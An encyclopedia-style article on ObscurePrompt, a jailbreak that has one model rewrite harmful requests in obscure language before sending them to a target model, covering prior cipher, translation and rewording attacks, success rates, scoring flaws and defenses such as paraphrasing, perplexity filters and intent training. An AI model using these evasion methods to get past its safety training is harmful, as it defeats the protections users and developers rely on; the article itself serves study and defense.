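# ObscurePrompt: jailbreaking language models by rewriting harmful requests in obscure language

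## Safety training and disguised requests before June 2024

ObscurePrompt is a method for jailbreaking large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which means getting them to answer requests their developers trained them to refuse. One language model rewrites a harmful request in obscure wording, and the attacker sends the result to the target model. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*, first released in June 2024. They think it works because developers teach refusal on ordinary text, and this training carries over poorly to out-of-distribution input, meaning text unlike the training examples.

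By June 2024, researchers had been studying disguised requests for about a year. Several groups had shown that a model could refuse a plain request but answer the same request in disguise, and one of them had proposed the explanation that Huang and colleagues adopted. Developers have since replaced the models in those experiments, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, so the success rates don't describe current models. Researchers still discuss the proposed causes.

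### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. The model picks up grammar, facts, many languages and many formats that nobody set out to teach it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that the collection also contains a substantial amount of objectionable material. A model that has only been pretrained can reproduce that material too.

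Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in the survey *JailbreakZoo*, describe two ways of doing it. In the simpler one, developers assemble N requests x_i, each with the answer y_i that the model ought to give, which for a harmful request can be a refusal. They then adjust the model's parameters θ to make the average error as small as possible:

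L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here f_θ(x_i) is the model's answer and ℓ measures how far it is from the desired one. The alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and developers train a separate reward model R to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the language model to raise its expected reward, J(θ) = E[R(y|x)], over requests x and its own answers y. If raters prefer that the model refuse harmful requests, it becomes more likely to refuse them.

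Both quantities are averages over the requests that the developers included, so neither directly constrains what the model does with a request in some other form. Refusal may well carry over, since models do generalize from their examples, but developers have to test how far it does.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the definition of a jailbreak that much later work uses. An attacker takes a prompt P that a model has been trained to refuse and submits a modified prompt P′, hoping to get an on-topic answer to P. They labeled each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic answer, or unclear. They used "unclear" when the model misread the prompt or answered something else. They did not grade answers for accuracy, so a "successful" jailbreak in their results means that the model failed to refuse, and is little evidence of how useful the answer would have been.

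### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a developer might train a recipe assistant to follow instructions about format and to add an allergy warning to any recipe with nuts. If a user asks for only the ingredients of a walnut cake, with no other text, the assistant cannot do both. If its training on format was stronger, it leaves out the warning.

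Mismatched generalization occurs when a model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training does not cover. Suppose a developer uses only English examples to train a book-club assistant not to reveal how novels end, but the model also learned Portuguese in pretraining. The model may answer a Portuguese question about the last chapter because it can process the question but was never trained to refuse such questions in Portuguese. Wei and colleagues attribute the mismatch to pretraining data being far larger and more varied than safety training data.

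The researchers tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests taken from the developers' own safety evaluations. To test competing objectives, they compared attacks with altered versions of the same attacks. One attack placed constraints on the form of the answer, and GPT-4 complied with a quarter of the requests. When the researchers reversed the constraints, it complied with none. This is fairly good evidence that the conflict between instructions caused GPT-4 to comply, since the two prompts were otherwise much alike.

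To test mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues used Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests when both request and answer were in Base64, compared with 3% with no attack. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its outcomes were unclear because it could not follow the encoding. The weakness appeared only in the model that could follow Base64, as the explanation predicts. They concluded that larger models would not solve the problem and might worsen it, unless safety mechanisms became as sophisticated as the models.

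The same experiment shows that an unfamiliar form may achieve little alone. GPT-4 answered only 9% of requests, about three out of 32, when the request was in Base64 but the answer was to be in plain text. The strongest single attack combined techniques of both kinds and got answers to 94%. The success of an attack that combines the two causes therefore may not reveal how much each contributed.

Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data or internals of GPT-4 and Claude, and described their confirmation of the two causes as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for failure insufficiently understood. But researchers continue to use the hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, takes mismatched generalization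 as the starting point for new tests.

### Disguise by encoding, by language and by wording

An obfuscation-based jailbreak keeps the meaning of a request and changes its form. Those that preceded ObscurePrompt change the encoding, the language, or the wording and style. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same division in *SORRY-Bench*, a refusal benchmark that appeared in the same month as ObscurePrompt. They rephrased 440 unsafe instructions in 20 ways, grouped under writing style, persuasion, encoding and translation, and tested more than 50 models on them.

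Ciphers gave the clearest early evidence on encoding. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) found that safety training in natural language often failed to carry over to enciphered text, and that the more capable model was less safe. Their best English cipher got past the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo 23.7% of the time on average and that of GPT-4 72.1% of the time. They took this to confirm mismatched generalization, but something in the prompts besides the encoding must have contributed, because on requests about crime, a variant with no real cipher drew unsafe answers from GPT-4 70.9% of the time, close to the 73.4% for the most effective real cipher.

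Translation works the same way when a model has learned a language reasonably well in pretraining but has seen few or no refusals in it. Xie and colleagues found that models refuse inconsistently in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. But a model that can barely read a language cannot give a harmful answer in it. How well translation works therefore depends on the gap between a model's ability in the language and its safety training in it, and this gap is not necessarily widest for the rarest languages.

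Changing a request's wording or style leaves it readable and in the same language. Wei and colleagues had already listed replacing sensitive words with synonyms as an example of obfuscation, and Xie and colleagues found that uncommon dialects and technical terms also made refusals less consistent. In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) had a model reword forbidden questions in milder language. GPT-4 then answered 85.4% of them and GPT-3.5 answered 81.0%.

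Takemoto also asked the models each original question 25 times without any attack, and GPT-4 answered 46.9% of the questions at least once. In some categories, such as political lobbying, it answered every question. Rewording the questions raised the rate substantially, but GPT-4 reached roughly half of the headline figure without it.

ObscurePrompt belongs with the attacks on wording and style. Takemoto's attack uses mild wording, which makes a harmful request look more ordinary, while ObscurePrompt uses obscure wording, which makes it look stranger. Only the obscure version obviously fits the theory of out-of-distribution input. Takemoto's attack may work simply because models refuse less when the alarming words are gone. This could also explain ObscurePrompt's results, since obscure wording removes familiar alarming words too.

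ObscurePrompt obscures a seed prompt that already combines the request with known jailbreak techniques. These techniques exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, which Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. The finished prompt draws on both proposed causes, like the strongest attack in the 2023 experiments, so a high success rate does not by itself measure the effect of obscurity.

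### Rival attacks and the scoring of success

Huang and colleagues compared their method with four others. Two are white-box attacks, which need the target model's internal parameters or the probabilities it computes. The other two are black-box attacks, which need only its answers.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method from Zou and colleagues, leaves the request unchanged and searches for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes a compliant answer more likely when added to it. AutoDAN, a white-box method from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters candidates and keeps the best, so that the text stays readable. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) presents PAIR, a black-box method in which one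 language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's responses, often succeeding in fewer than twenty attempts. Huang and colleagues describe DeepInception, also black-box, as wrapping the request in nested fictional scenes.

None of the four attacks relies mainly on making the request itself obscure. Comparing ObscurePrompt with them can therefore show its relative strength, but not whether that strength comes from obscurity.

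Such comparisons usually use the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack counts as successful. The definition doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker gets, so rates from studies that allow different numbers of attempts are hard to compare. Zou and colleagues, for example, reached 34.5% on GPT-4 with their best single suffix, and 46.9% when they tried several and counted a request as successful if any of them worked.

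Most of the requests came from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for their 2023 paper. They describe 500 harmful behaviors phrased as instructions, on themes such as cybercrime, discrimination and misinformation, but the list that Liu and colleagues and later Huang and colleagues used has 520. Xie and colleagues observe that all of AdvBench's requests are imperatives, although earlier work had found that models may respond differently when the same request is phrased as a question. They also found that ten existing datasets, including AdvBench, together had far more requests about fraud than about self-harm. Success rates on AdvBench are therefore measured on a rather uniform set of requests.

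Researchers also need a way to decide whether each answer is a success. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a fixed list of phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies. The method takes little computation and is easy to repeat. But Liu and colleagues noticed that it counts an off-topic answer without an apology as a success and may count a harmful answer that opens with an ethical warning as a failure. When they had a language model recheck the answers, GCG's success rate on the open model Vicuna-7B fell from 97% to 88%, while AutoDAN's on Llama 2 rose from 61% to 66%.

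Chao and colleagues compared the rule-based scoring from the GCG study with human judgment. Three expert annotators labeled 100 pairs of prompts and answers, about half of them jailbreaks, and the scoring agreed with the majority verdict in 80% of cases. It marked 23% of the harmless outcomes as jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues made a similar check on their own experiments and found agreement above 95% in each of four batches. The two results need not conflict, since any scoring rule would do well on an easy batch in which the answers are either blunt refusals or full compliance.

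Keyword matching is less reliable for disguised requests than for plain ones. In 2023 experiments by Wei and colleagues, 62% of GPT-4's outcomes and 91% of Claude's were unclear when the request was in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. Keyword matching has no category for unclear outcomes. If a model misreads an obscure request and writes about something else, keyword matching counts the attack as a success.

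## The 2024 study and its attack success rates

Huang and colleagues submitted the first version of their study, *ObscurePrompt* (2024), on 19 June 2024 and later revised and retitled it. The first author's *Publications* list places the retitled paper at CIKM 2025, a conference on information and knowledge management, so a peer-reviewed version exists. The revision added PAIR to the rival attacks. It also added a comparison of the automatic scoring with human judgment and a test of whether rewriting a request preserves its meaning.

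### The explanation and the embedding plot

Huang and colleagues suppose that a model infers from a prompt whether it is harmful or harmless, and responds accordingly. They call the line between the two the model's ethical decision boundary. Writing p for the prompt and r for a response, their idea comes to this:

P(r | p) = P(r | p, harmful) × P(harmful | p) + P(r | p, harmless) × P(harmless | p)

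The model may interpret a prompt p as harmful or harmless. To get the probability of a given response, multiply the probability of each interpretation by the probability of the response under that interpretation, then add the two results. Huang and colleagues argue that obscure text weakens the model's inference about harm, so P(harmful | p) falls for a harmful request.

Suppose a model complies with 2% of the prompts it takes as harmful and 98% of those it takes as harmless. If it assigns a plainly worded request a 95% probability of being harmful, it complies about 7% of the time. If obscure wording lowers that probability to 50%, it complies half the time, although it still complies with only 2% of the prompts it takes as harmful.

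The formula states the hypothesis but is not evidence for it. It is also compatible with an explanation based on competing objectives, since the instructions in the seed prompt could raise P(r | p, harmful), the chance that the model complies even when it detects the harm.

As evidence, the researchers plotted embeddings from Llama2-7b, a small open model from Meta. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text internally, and texts that the model processes similarly tend to have similar embeddings. The researchers plotted harmless questions, 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and the same requests after GPT-4 rewrote them in obscure language. They also plotted plain and obscure versions of the full prompts, which included the jailbreak techniques.

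For this model at least, the obscured requests still fell in the harmful group when no jailbreak techniques were added. This fits the decision to combine obscurity with other techniques, but it counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which unfamiliar wording alone is enough to make a harmful request look harmless.

The full obscure prompts in the plot had already worked in the researchers' experiments, so the plot does not show where a typical obscure prompt would fall. The groups also differed in grammar, which may explain some of the distance between them. The harmless texts were "how to" questions written by another model, while AdvBench consists of commands.

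### Seed prompt, rewriting and repetition

The seed prompt uses one or more of four known jailbreak techniques, which are all instructions about the model's role or the form of its answer. GPT-4 then rewrites the text in obscure language. The attacker repeats the process to get several variants and sends them to the target model.

In the published algorithm, each round starts from a new seed prompt, so the variants are independent of one another. The paper's abstract mentions iterative transformations, which might wrongly suggest that GPT-4 makes one text steadily more obscure. The main experiments used five variants for each request and counted an attack as successful if at least one worked.

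Trying more variants of a prompt raised the success rate against every model. On Vicuna-7b, an open model with weak safeguards, most of the gain came with the second variant, while GPT-4's rate kept rising up to the fifth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic behind such gains. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A method that works on 1% of attempts therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the method itself hasn't improved.

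With all four techniques, ObscurePrompt reached a 29% attack success rate on GPT-4. If all requests were equally hard, a success rate of about 6.6% for each of the five variants would produce that figure. Some requests are surely easier than others, so the average rate per variant was higher than 6.6%, but no more than 29%.

### The scores and the rival attacks

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, with no defense in place. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. For AutoDAN, the table shows the better of two versions.

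| Target model | GCG | AutoDAN | DeepInception | ObscurePrompt, headline score | ObscurePrompt, all four techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 97.10 | 97.30 | 96.73 | 93.73 | 100.00 |
| Llama2-7b | 45.40 | 60.80 | 30.51 | 66.64 | 83.71 |
| Llama2-70b | – | – | 12.28 | 50.82 | 75.25 |
| Llama3-8b | 1.20 | 17.51 | 0.96 | 31.05 | 52.45 |
| Llama3-70b | – | – | 1.34 | 25.52 | 22.48 |
| ChatGPT | – | – | 70.24 | 89.31 | 86.32 |
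| GPT-4 | – | – | 23.22 | 26.97 | 29.00 |

ObscurePrompt's headline scores are lower than those of GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception on Vicuna-7b, but higher than those of every rival tested on the other models. Its largest lead is 38.5 percentage points on Llama2-70b, where DeepInception was the only rival tested because the researchers found GCG and AutoDAN too resource-intensive to run on models of that size.

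ObscurePrompt's lead nearly disappeared on GPT-4, where PAIR scored 25.28%, only 1.7 points lower. A rate near 27% measured on a few hundred requests has a standard error of about two points, so the result doesn't establish that ObscurePrompt was the stronger attack on the most capable model in the study.

Huang and colleagues probably took their GCG and AutoDAN scores for Vicuna-7b and Llama2-7b from Liu and colleagues instead of running the attacks again. Five of the six scores, which cover GCG and two versions of AutoDAN, match the earlier study to the nearest tenth of a point. The exception is one AutoDAN score on Vicuna-7b, which is 97.00% in the later study and 97.69% in the earlier one. If the scores were reused, they come from a different experiment, which used all 520 AdvBench requests and one final prompt per request. GCG and AutoDAN had advantages of their own, since both search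 through many candidates using the target's internal probabilities. But ObscurePrompt's six-point lead on Llama2-7b is too small to mean much when the conditions differ this much.

### What the headline scores average

The two ObscurePrompt columns differ because the headline score is an average across nine configurations of the attack, not the score of the full attack. The paper doesn't explain this, but it can be worked out from a second set of results. Huang and colleagues tested each of the four techniques alone, each combination of three, and all four together. On Llama2-7b, the nine success rates were 84.40, 33.26, 87.84, 65.60, 49.54, 80.96, 88.76, 25.69 and 83.71%. Their mean is 66.64%, which equals the headline score.

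The same calculation reproduces the headline scores for Vicuna-7b, Llama2-70b, ChatGPT and GPT-4. For the two Llama 3 models, however, the headline scores match the mean of eight configurations, excluding the one with all four techniques. Including it would change the scores only slightly, from 31.05% to 33.43% for Llama3-8b and from 25.52% to 25.18% for Llama3-70b.

The averaging matters more, because an attacker would use the best configuration available, and a mean that includes weak ones understates what the method could do. The full attack beat the headline score on five of the seven models and succeeded on every request to Vicuna-7b. The headline score is therefore best read as the performance of a typical configuration, which makes it an odd figure to compare with the finished form of a rival attack.

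The researchers appear to have scored 436 requests rather than all 520. The rates for single configurations fit whole numbers of requests out of 436, while most don't fit whole numbers out of 520. On Llama2-7b, for instance, 84.40% is 368 out of 436 and 33.26% is 145 out of 436. Of the 56 rates for configurations with fewer than four techniques, 52 fit when rounded and the other four fit when truncated.

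The full attack's rates do not fit this pattern because the researchers made ten variants for that configuration and averaged the result over all 252 ways of choosing five of them.

If the figure of 436 requests is correct, 84 of AdvBench's 520 are missing. GPT-4, which did the rewriting, has safety training and may have declined to rewrite some of them. The remaining requests could then be milder than the full set, which would favor ObscurePrompt over any rival method scored on all 520. This is only a guess, but a list of the requests used would show whether it is right.

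### The missing plain-language control

One could measure the effect of obscure wording by comparing success rates for the same seed prompts in plain language and after rewriting. Huang and colleagues scored only configurations that combined obscure wording with at least one jailbreak technique. They therefore give no success rate for obscured requests without a technique, or for plain seed prompts, although they had written some and included them in the embedding plot.

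The ObscurePrompt results show how much the techniques matter, because obscure rewriting was present throughout while the techniques varied. On Llama2-7b, one technique alone had an attack success rate of 25.69%, and another reached 80.96%. Removing the stronger one from the full set of four cut the rate from 83.71% to 49.54%. On GPT-4, single techniques ranged from 15.60% to 35.09%, and the best of them outperformed all four together, as it also did on ChatGPT.

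The presence or absence of obscure wording can't explain differences this large. Obscure wording may still have helped, since every technique might have done worse in plain language. The researchers also tested a paraphrase defense, in which another model rewords the prompt before the target sees it. That test gives only indirect evidence of whether obscurity helps, because rewording can disrupt the techniques as well as the obscure style.

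### Larger models and weaker models

The attack succeeded less often on the larger Llama models. The headline score fell from 66.64% on Llama2-7b to 50.82% on Llama2-70b, and from 31.05% on Llama3-8b to 25.52% on Llama3-70b. In discussing model size, the paper says that success rates were significantly higher on larger models, but "higher" is almost certainly a slip for "lower", because the same passage concludes that larger models resist the attack better.

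GPT-4 was far less vulnerable to ObscurePrompt than ChatGPT was, which fits poorly with mismatched generalization. With Base64 and ciphers, GPT-4 was easier to attack than its weaker predecessor, as the theory predicts. Obscure English may be a different case, since even a small model can follow much of it, and the larger models may also have had better safety training. Even so, this result does not support the theory as the cipher results did.

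Huang and colleagues list as a limitation that the attack is less effective on less capable models, which struggle to understand obscure text and may give answers that are useless to an attacker. Yet Vicuna-7b has the highest attack success rate in the study. Both can be true only if the success rate counts useless answers as successes, which keyword matching can do.

### How far to trust the scoring

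Some of the techniques in the seed prompt are instructions to avoid the phrases that keyword matching looks for. A model could follow these instructions but refuse in other words, and keyword matching would count the refusal as a successful attack.

The human check in the revision is the best evidence that this did not happen often. It covered four batches of 120 to 128 answers each, and agreement ranged from 95.31% to 96.88%. Four to six disagreements per batch is a good result for such a simple method.

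An agreement rate does not distinguish missed successes from false ones, however, and false successes distort the score more because a request counts as a success if any one of its five answers does. Suppose that keyword matching wrongly passes 4% of failed answers. If the errors are independent, about 18% (1 − 0.96^5) of requests with five failed answers would still count as successes. The true inflation is probably smaller, because some disagreements would be missed successes and errors would tend to cluster on the same requests. Even a modest version of this effect would matter for GPT-4, which scored 27%, but it would matter much less for ChatGPT, which scored 89%.

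Later work gives more reason for caution. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, not including ObscurePrompt, on three open models with 50 AdvBench requests. The average success rate was 68.3% under keyword matching, but 26.8% when a language model scored the answers by the criteria of StrongREJECT. This published method gives refusals zero and rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are. The attack most like ObscurePrompt repeatedly rewords the request. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 100% under keyword matching and 4% under the stricter method. The drop on Vicuna-7b was smaller, from 98% to 64%.

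The largest gap was for translation into low-resource languages, which scored 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under the stricter method. The researchers reviewed 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A model could similarly misunderstand obscure English, and explain or rephrase a difficult passage instead of acting on it.

Nguyen and colleagues had not checked their stricter scorer against human labels, and they note that a disagreement between two scorers does not show which is wrong. Two other studies made that comparison. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that keyword matching corresponded poorly with human judgment and that most other automatic methods overestimated success. Attacks often failed because the answers were unhelpful, mainly due to irrelevant content that the attack itself had introduced. *An Empirical Measurement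 of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six scoring methods with human labels and found that agreement varied substantially, even among methods that used the same underlying model. Methods that assessed refusal and answer quality separately did better than those that asked for a single overall verdict.

These findings need not contradict the agreement of 95% or more in the revision. People will usually agree with keyword matching if they judge only whether a model refused, but less often if they judge whether the answer would help someone do harm.

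The answers that Huang and colleagues present as successes illustrate the difference. GPT-4 refused a plain request about exploiting software vulnerabilities. Given an obscured version with no jailbreak techniques, it warned about law and ethics and outlined a defensive tool for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Under the full attack, it recommended learning how systems operate and consulting public databases of known vulnerabilities, and presented this as ethical hacking. In another example, Llama3-8b answered a request about intruding into computer systems with the headings of a general project plan, such as setting objectives and assigning roles.

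The paper prints only the beginnings of these answers. Those parts would give an attacker very little, though the rest may have been more harmful. The model did stop refusing in each case, so the examples show a failure of safety training as Wei and colleagues used the term.

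## Defenses against obscure prompts, from 2024 to 2026

When safety training fails on obscure prompts, developers can reword prompts before the model sees them or block those that look unusual. Huang and colleagues considered both defenses. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues had already tried them in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) against GCG, an attack that adds a gibberish string to a harmful request. Defenses from 2025 and 2026 depend less on wording. They try to work out what the user wants or check what the model is about to answer.

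### Paraphrasing the prompt

Jain and colleagues reasoned that a paraphraser, the model that rewords the prompt, would keep the meaning of an ordinary instruction but lose the exact characters that make a GCG string work. ObscurePrompt doesn't need exact characters, so it is a harder test for this defense.

Huang and colleagues used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to paraphrase prompts with all four jailbreak techniques. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, from the first version of their paper, *ObscurePrompt*.

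| Target model | No defense | Paraphrased by ChatGPT | Paraphrased by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 100.00 | 69.43 | 74.31 |
| Llama2-7b | 83.71 | 40.42 | 31.02 |
| Llama2-70b | 75.25 | 24.42 | 27.88 |
| Llama3-8b | 52.45 | 14.75 | 13.39 |
| Llama3-70b | 22.48 | 26.50 | 17.93 |
| ChatGPT | 86.32 | 52.53 | 65.51 |
| GPT-4 | 29.00 | 29.89 | 17.74 |

Paraphrasing the prompts made the attack much less successful against most models. The success rate fell by the most percentage points for Llama2-7b, with GPT-4 as the paraphraser, and by the largest proportion for Llama3-8b, about three quarters. But more than half of the requests to ChatGPT still succeeded, whichever model did the paraphrasing.

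The success rate fell for every model when GPT-4 did the paraphrasing. Huang and colleagues state this result without limiting it to GPT-4's paraphrases, but with ChatGPT as the paraphraser, the rate rose from 22.48% to 26.50% on Llama3-70b and from 29.00% to 29.89% on GPT-4. On a few hundred requests, both rises could be chance, but there is no sign that ChatGPT's paraphrases protected these two models, which were already the most resistant.

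It is also unclear what the paraphrasers were told to do, because Huang and colleagues describe the instruction in two incompatible ways. In the results, they describe an ordinary request to paraphrase, but in the experimental setup they describe a request to make the text more obscure, which is the attack's own rewriting step. The setup description is probably a mistake, since they attribute the lower success rates to the paraphrased prompts being less obscure. If it is correct, the prompts were obscured a second time, and the lower rates would count against the theory that obscurity makes the attack work.

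Even with the ordinary instruction, the paraphraser may have damaged the jailbreak techniques as well as removing the obscure wording. Such damage could account for much of the effect on Llama2-70b, where paraphrasing cut the success rate from 75.25% to 24.42%. Leaving out the most effective technique, while keeping the wording obscure, cut the rate to 32.11%.

On Vicuna-7b, Llama3-8b and ChatGPT, paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate more than leaving out techniques ever did. Llama3-8b's rate was below 15% with either paraphraser, but at least 19.27% for every obscure prompt that kept at least one technique. Either the paraphrasers often removed all the techniques, or losing the obscure wording also lowered the rate. Huang and colleagues could have separated these explanations by also paraphrasing the plain seed prompts, because any drop there would have to come from damage to the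 techniques.

The scoring makes the remaining attack success rates somewhat uncertain. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have declined to paraphrase some prompts, in which case the target model would have received a refusal instead of a request. Keyword matching would count almost any polite reply to that refusal as a successful attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) shows how much a rule-based scorer can distort a comparison. Its rule-based scorer gave overall attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A second scorer, which judged the content of the answers, gave 17.2% and 18.4%.

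Paraphrasing can also make a model's answers to ordinary users worse. Jain and colleagues found that it worked well for most instructions but had this effect on some, so they recommended paraphrasing only prompts a detector had flagged. Huang and colleagues paraphrased only harmful requests, so their experiment did not measure the effect on ordinary users.

### Filtering by perplexity

One such detector uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it is defined by

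log PPL(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of an ordinary phrase the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens each time. If the probabilities for an obscure phrase are 1/2, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/8, its perplexity is about 11.3. A filter with a threshold of 8 would pass the ordinary phrase and block the obscure one.

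Jain and colleagues set the threshold of their perplexity filter at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that no plain request would trigger it. On five open models, the filter caught at least 99% of prompts with a GCG string. It also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and a variant that checked the text ten tokens at a time flagged about 9%. They judged that dropping one harmless request in ten would be unacceptable for a service, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses.

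Perplexity filters detect gibberish easily. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) compared eight defenses and found perplexity filtering effective against high-perplexity prompts, such as GCG's and translations into Zulu, but no defense stopped every attack. Obscure English is harder for perplexity filters to detect because it uses rare words in grammatical sentences.

Huang and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, a model from 2019. Obscure harmful prompts had a much higher average perplexity than harmless questions or plain harmful requests, but the distributions for harmless questions and full obscure prompts overlapped. They concluded from the overlap that a perplexity filter would block too many harmless requests, and that ObscurePrompt is robust to filtering. But in the limitations section of the same version, they wrote that the attack tends to do poorly against perplexity filtering because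 obscure text has high perplexity.

The data don't show which statement is right, because Huang and colleagues applied no threshold and reported neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Overlap alone doesn't determine how well a filter works. Suppose the log perplexities of harmless and obscure prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold wrongly blocks 5% of harmless prompts. If the two averages are one standard deviation apart, the filter catches 26% of the obscure prompts. If they are three apart, it catches 91%, even though the curves still overlap.

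A perplexity threshold chosen with GPT-2 might not work with another model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities computed with different language models are not comparable. A larger model trained on more obscure prose might assign the same prompts much lower perplexity.

### Training models to look for intent

Paraphrasing and perplexity filtering both act on a prompt's wording. Several groups have since built defenses that examine the user's intent or the model's answer. Four such studies from 2025 and 2026 did not test ObscurePrompt, so any effect on it can only be inferred from their results on similar attacks, such as PAIR, which also rewords requests.

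Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to write out the intent behind an instruction before responding to it. The training data included 100 disguised harmful instructions. For each one, a second model, which was also given the plain version of the request, wrote out the hidden intent and then a safe reply. The researchers added about five harmless instructions for every harmful one, also with statements of intent, to keep the trained models from treating every request as harmful.

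They tested the result on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 19%, and DeepInception's from 49% to zero. The defense was weakest on Qwen2.5-7B, where an attack that adapts its prompt to the target still succeeded 49% of the time, down from 99%.

Yeo and colleagues measured wrongful refusals with 250 harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question from a student who wants to "smash" an exam. The trained versions of Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused fewer of these than the original models. However, training also lowered Llama's accuracy on three reasoning tests by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points.

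In one comparison, they gave Llama further safety training on plain harmful requests, and PAIR's success rate rose from 88% to 98%. As the theory of mismatched generalization would predict, training the model to refuse more plain requests did not help it refuse reworded ones.

The intent-trained models had seen disguised requests in training, though, so some of their advantage may come from those examples rather than from stating the intent. Asking a model without intent training to analyze intent lowered PAIR's success rate to 32% on Llama but only from 99% to 89% on Qwen, which suggests the step helps some models much more than others. Yeo and colleagues left out cipher attacks because these succeeded less than half the time even without a defense, so their results provide little evidence about more extreme disguises.

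### Checking a draft answer

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that a harmful purpose is easier to hide in a prompt than in the answer. They therefore trained models to briefly summarize the intended answer in hidden reasoning and check the summary against safety policies before answering or refusing. Their training set had about 80,000 examples, but training on 500 gave comparable results.

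The evaluation used seven attack conditions, including PAIR and DeepInception, on requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 57% to 11%. Further training by reinforcement learning reduced it to about 1%. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored these answers and also supplied the reward for the reinforcement learning, so the last figure could be too low. But two other scorers not used in the training also rated that version safest on average.

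Wrongful refusals also fell, from 6.7% to 5.0% on three sets of harmless requests, and to 3.2% after reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning lost about four points of average accuracy on reasoning tests. The check also slowed a Qwen model, which took 77 seconds on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 58 seconds without the check. A variant that skips the check on ordinary questions took 62 seconds.

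This approach should work fairly well against obscure prompts, because a useful answer to an obscure harmful request has to contain the harmful content, which the check can then find. The check would be harder if the model copied the request's obscure style into its summary.

### Intervening while the model runs

Other defenses act on each prompt as it comes in, without changing the model's training. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) monitors how widely a model spreads its attention over the preceding text. It measures a baseline while the model reads the prompt. If attention stays more diffuse than the baseline while the model writes its answer, TERM shrinks or reverses the update that one layer makes to the model's internal representation of the text.

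The study's seven attacks included ciphers and translation, so it is more relevant to obfuscation than the tests of intent training are. Llama-3.1-8B resisted none of the cipher attacks without a defense and 99% of them with TERM. Its resistance rate rose from 22% to 97% for translated requests, and from 38% to 97% on average across all seven attacks. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. With TERM, the model ran at about 94% of its original speed.

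The gains varied a lot between models. On Qwen3-8B, average resistance rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%, and on Gemma3-4B the defense increased wrongful refusals from 8.7% to 11.7%. Dang and colleagues left attacks designed to get around TERM for future work, so the high figures apply to attackers who don't know about the defense.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, make small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model until OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores the answer for 13 kinds of harm, gives it a low enough score. On 2,000 disguised harmful prompts, the classifier flagged 218 of Llama 3.1-8B's answers without the method and none with it. This result is less impressive because the same classifier guides the changes and judges the answers.

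Harm scores did not rise on 210 disguised but harmless prompts. That doesn't rule out wrongful refusals, since a refusal of a harmless request would also score low. The adjustment took about 12 seconds for each prompt that needed it. It also requires access to the model's input representations, which outsiders don't have when a company offers a model only through an online interface.

### Classifiers around the model

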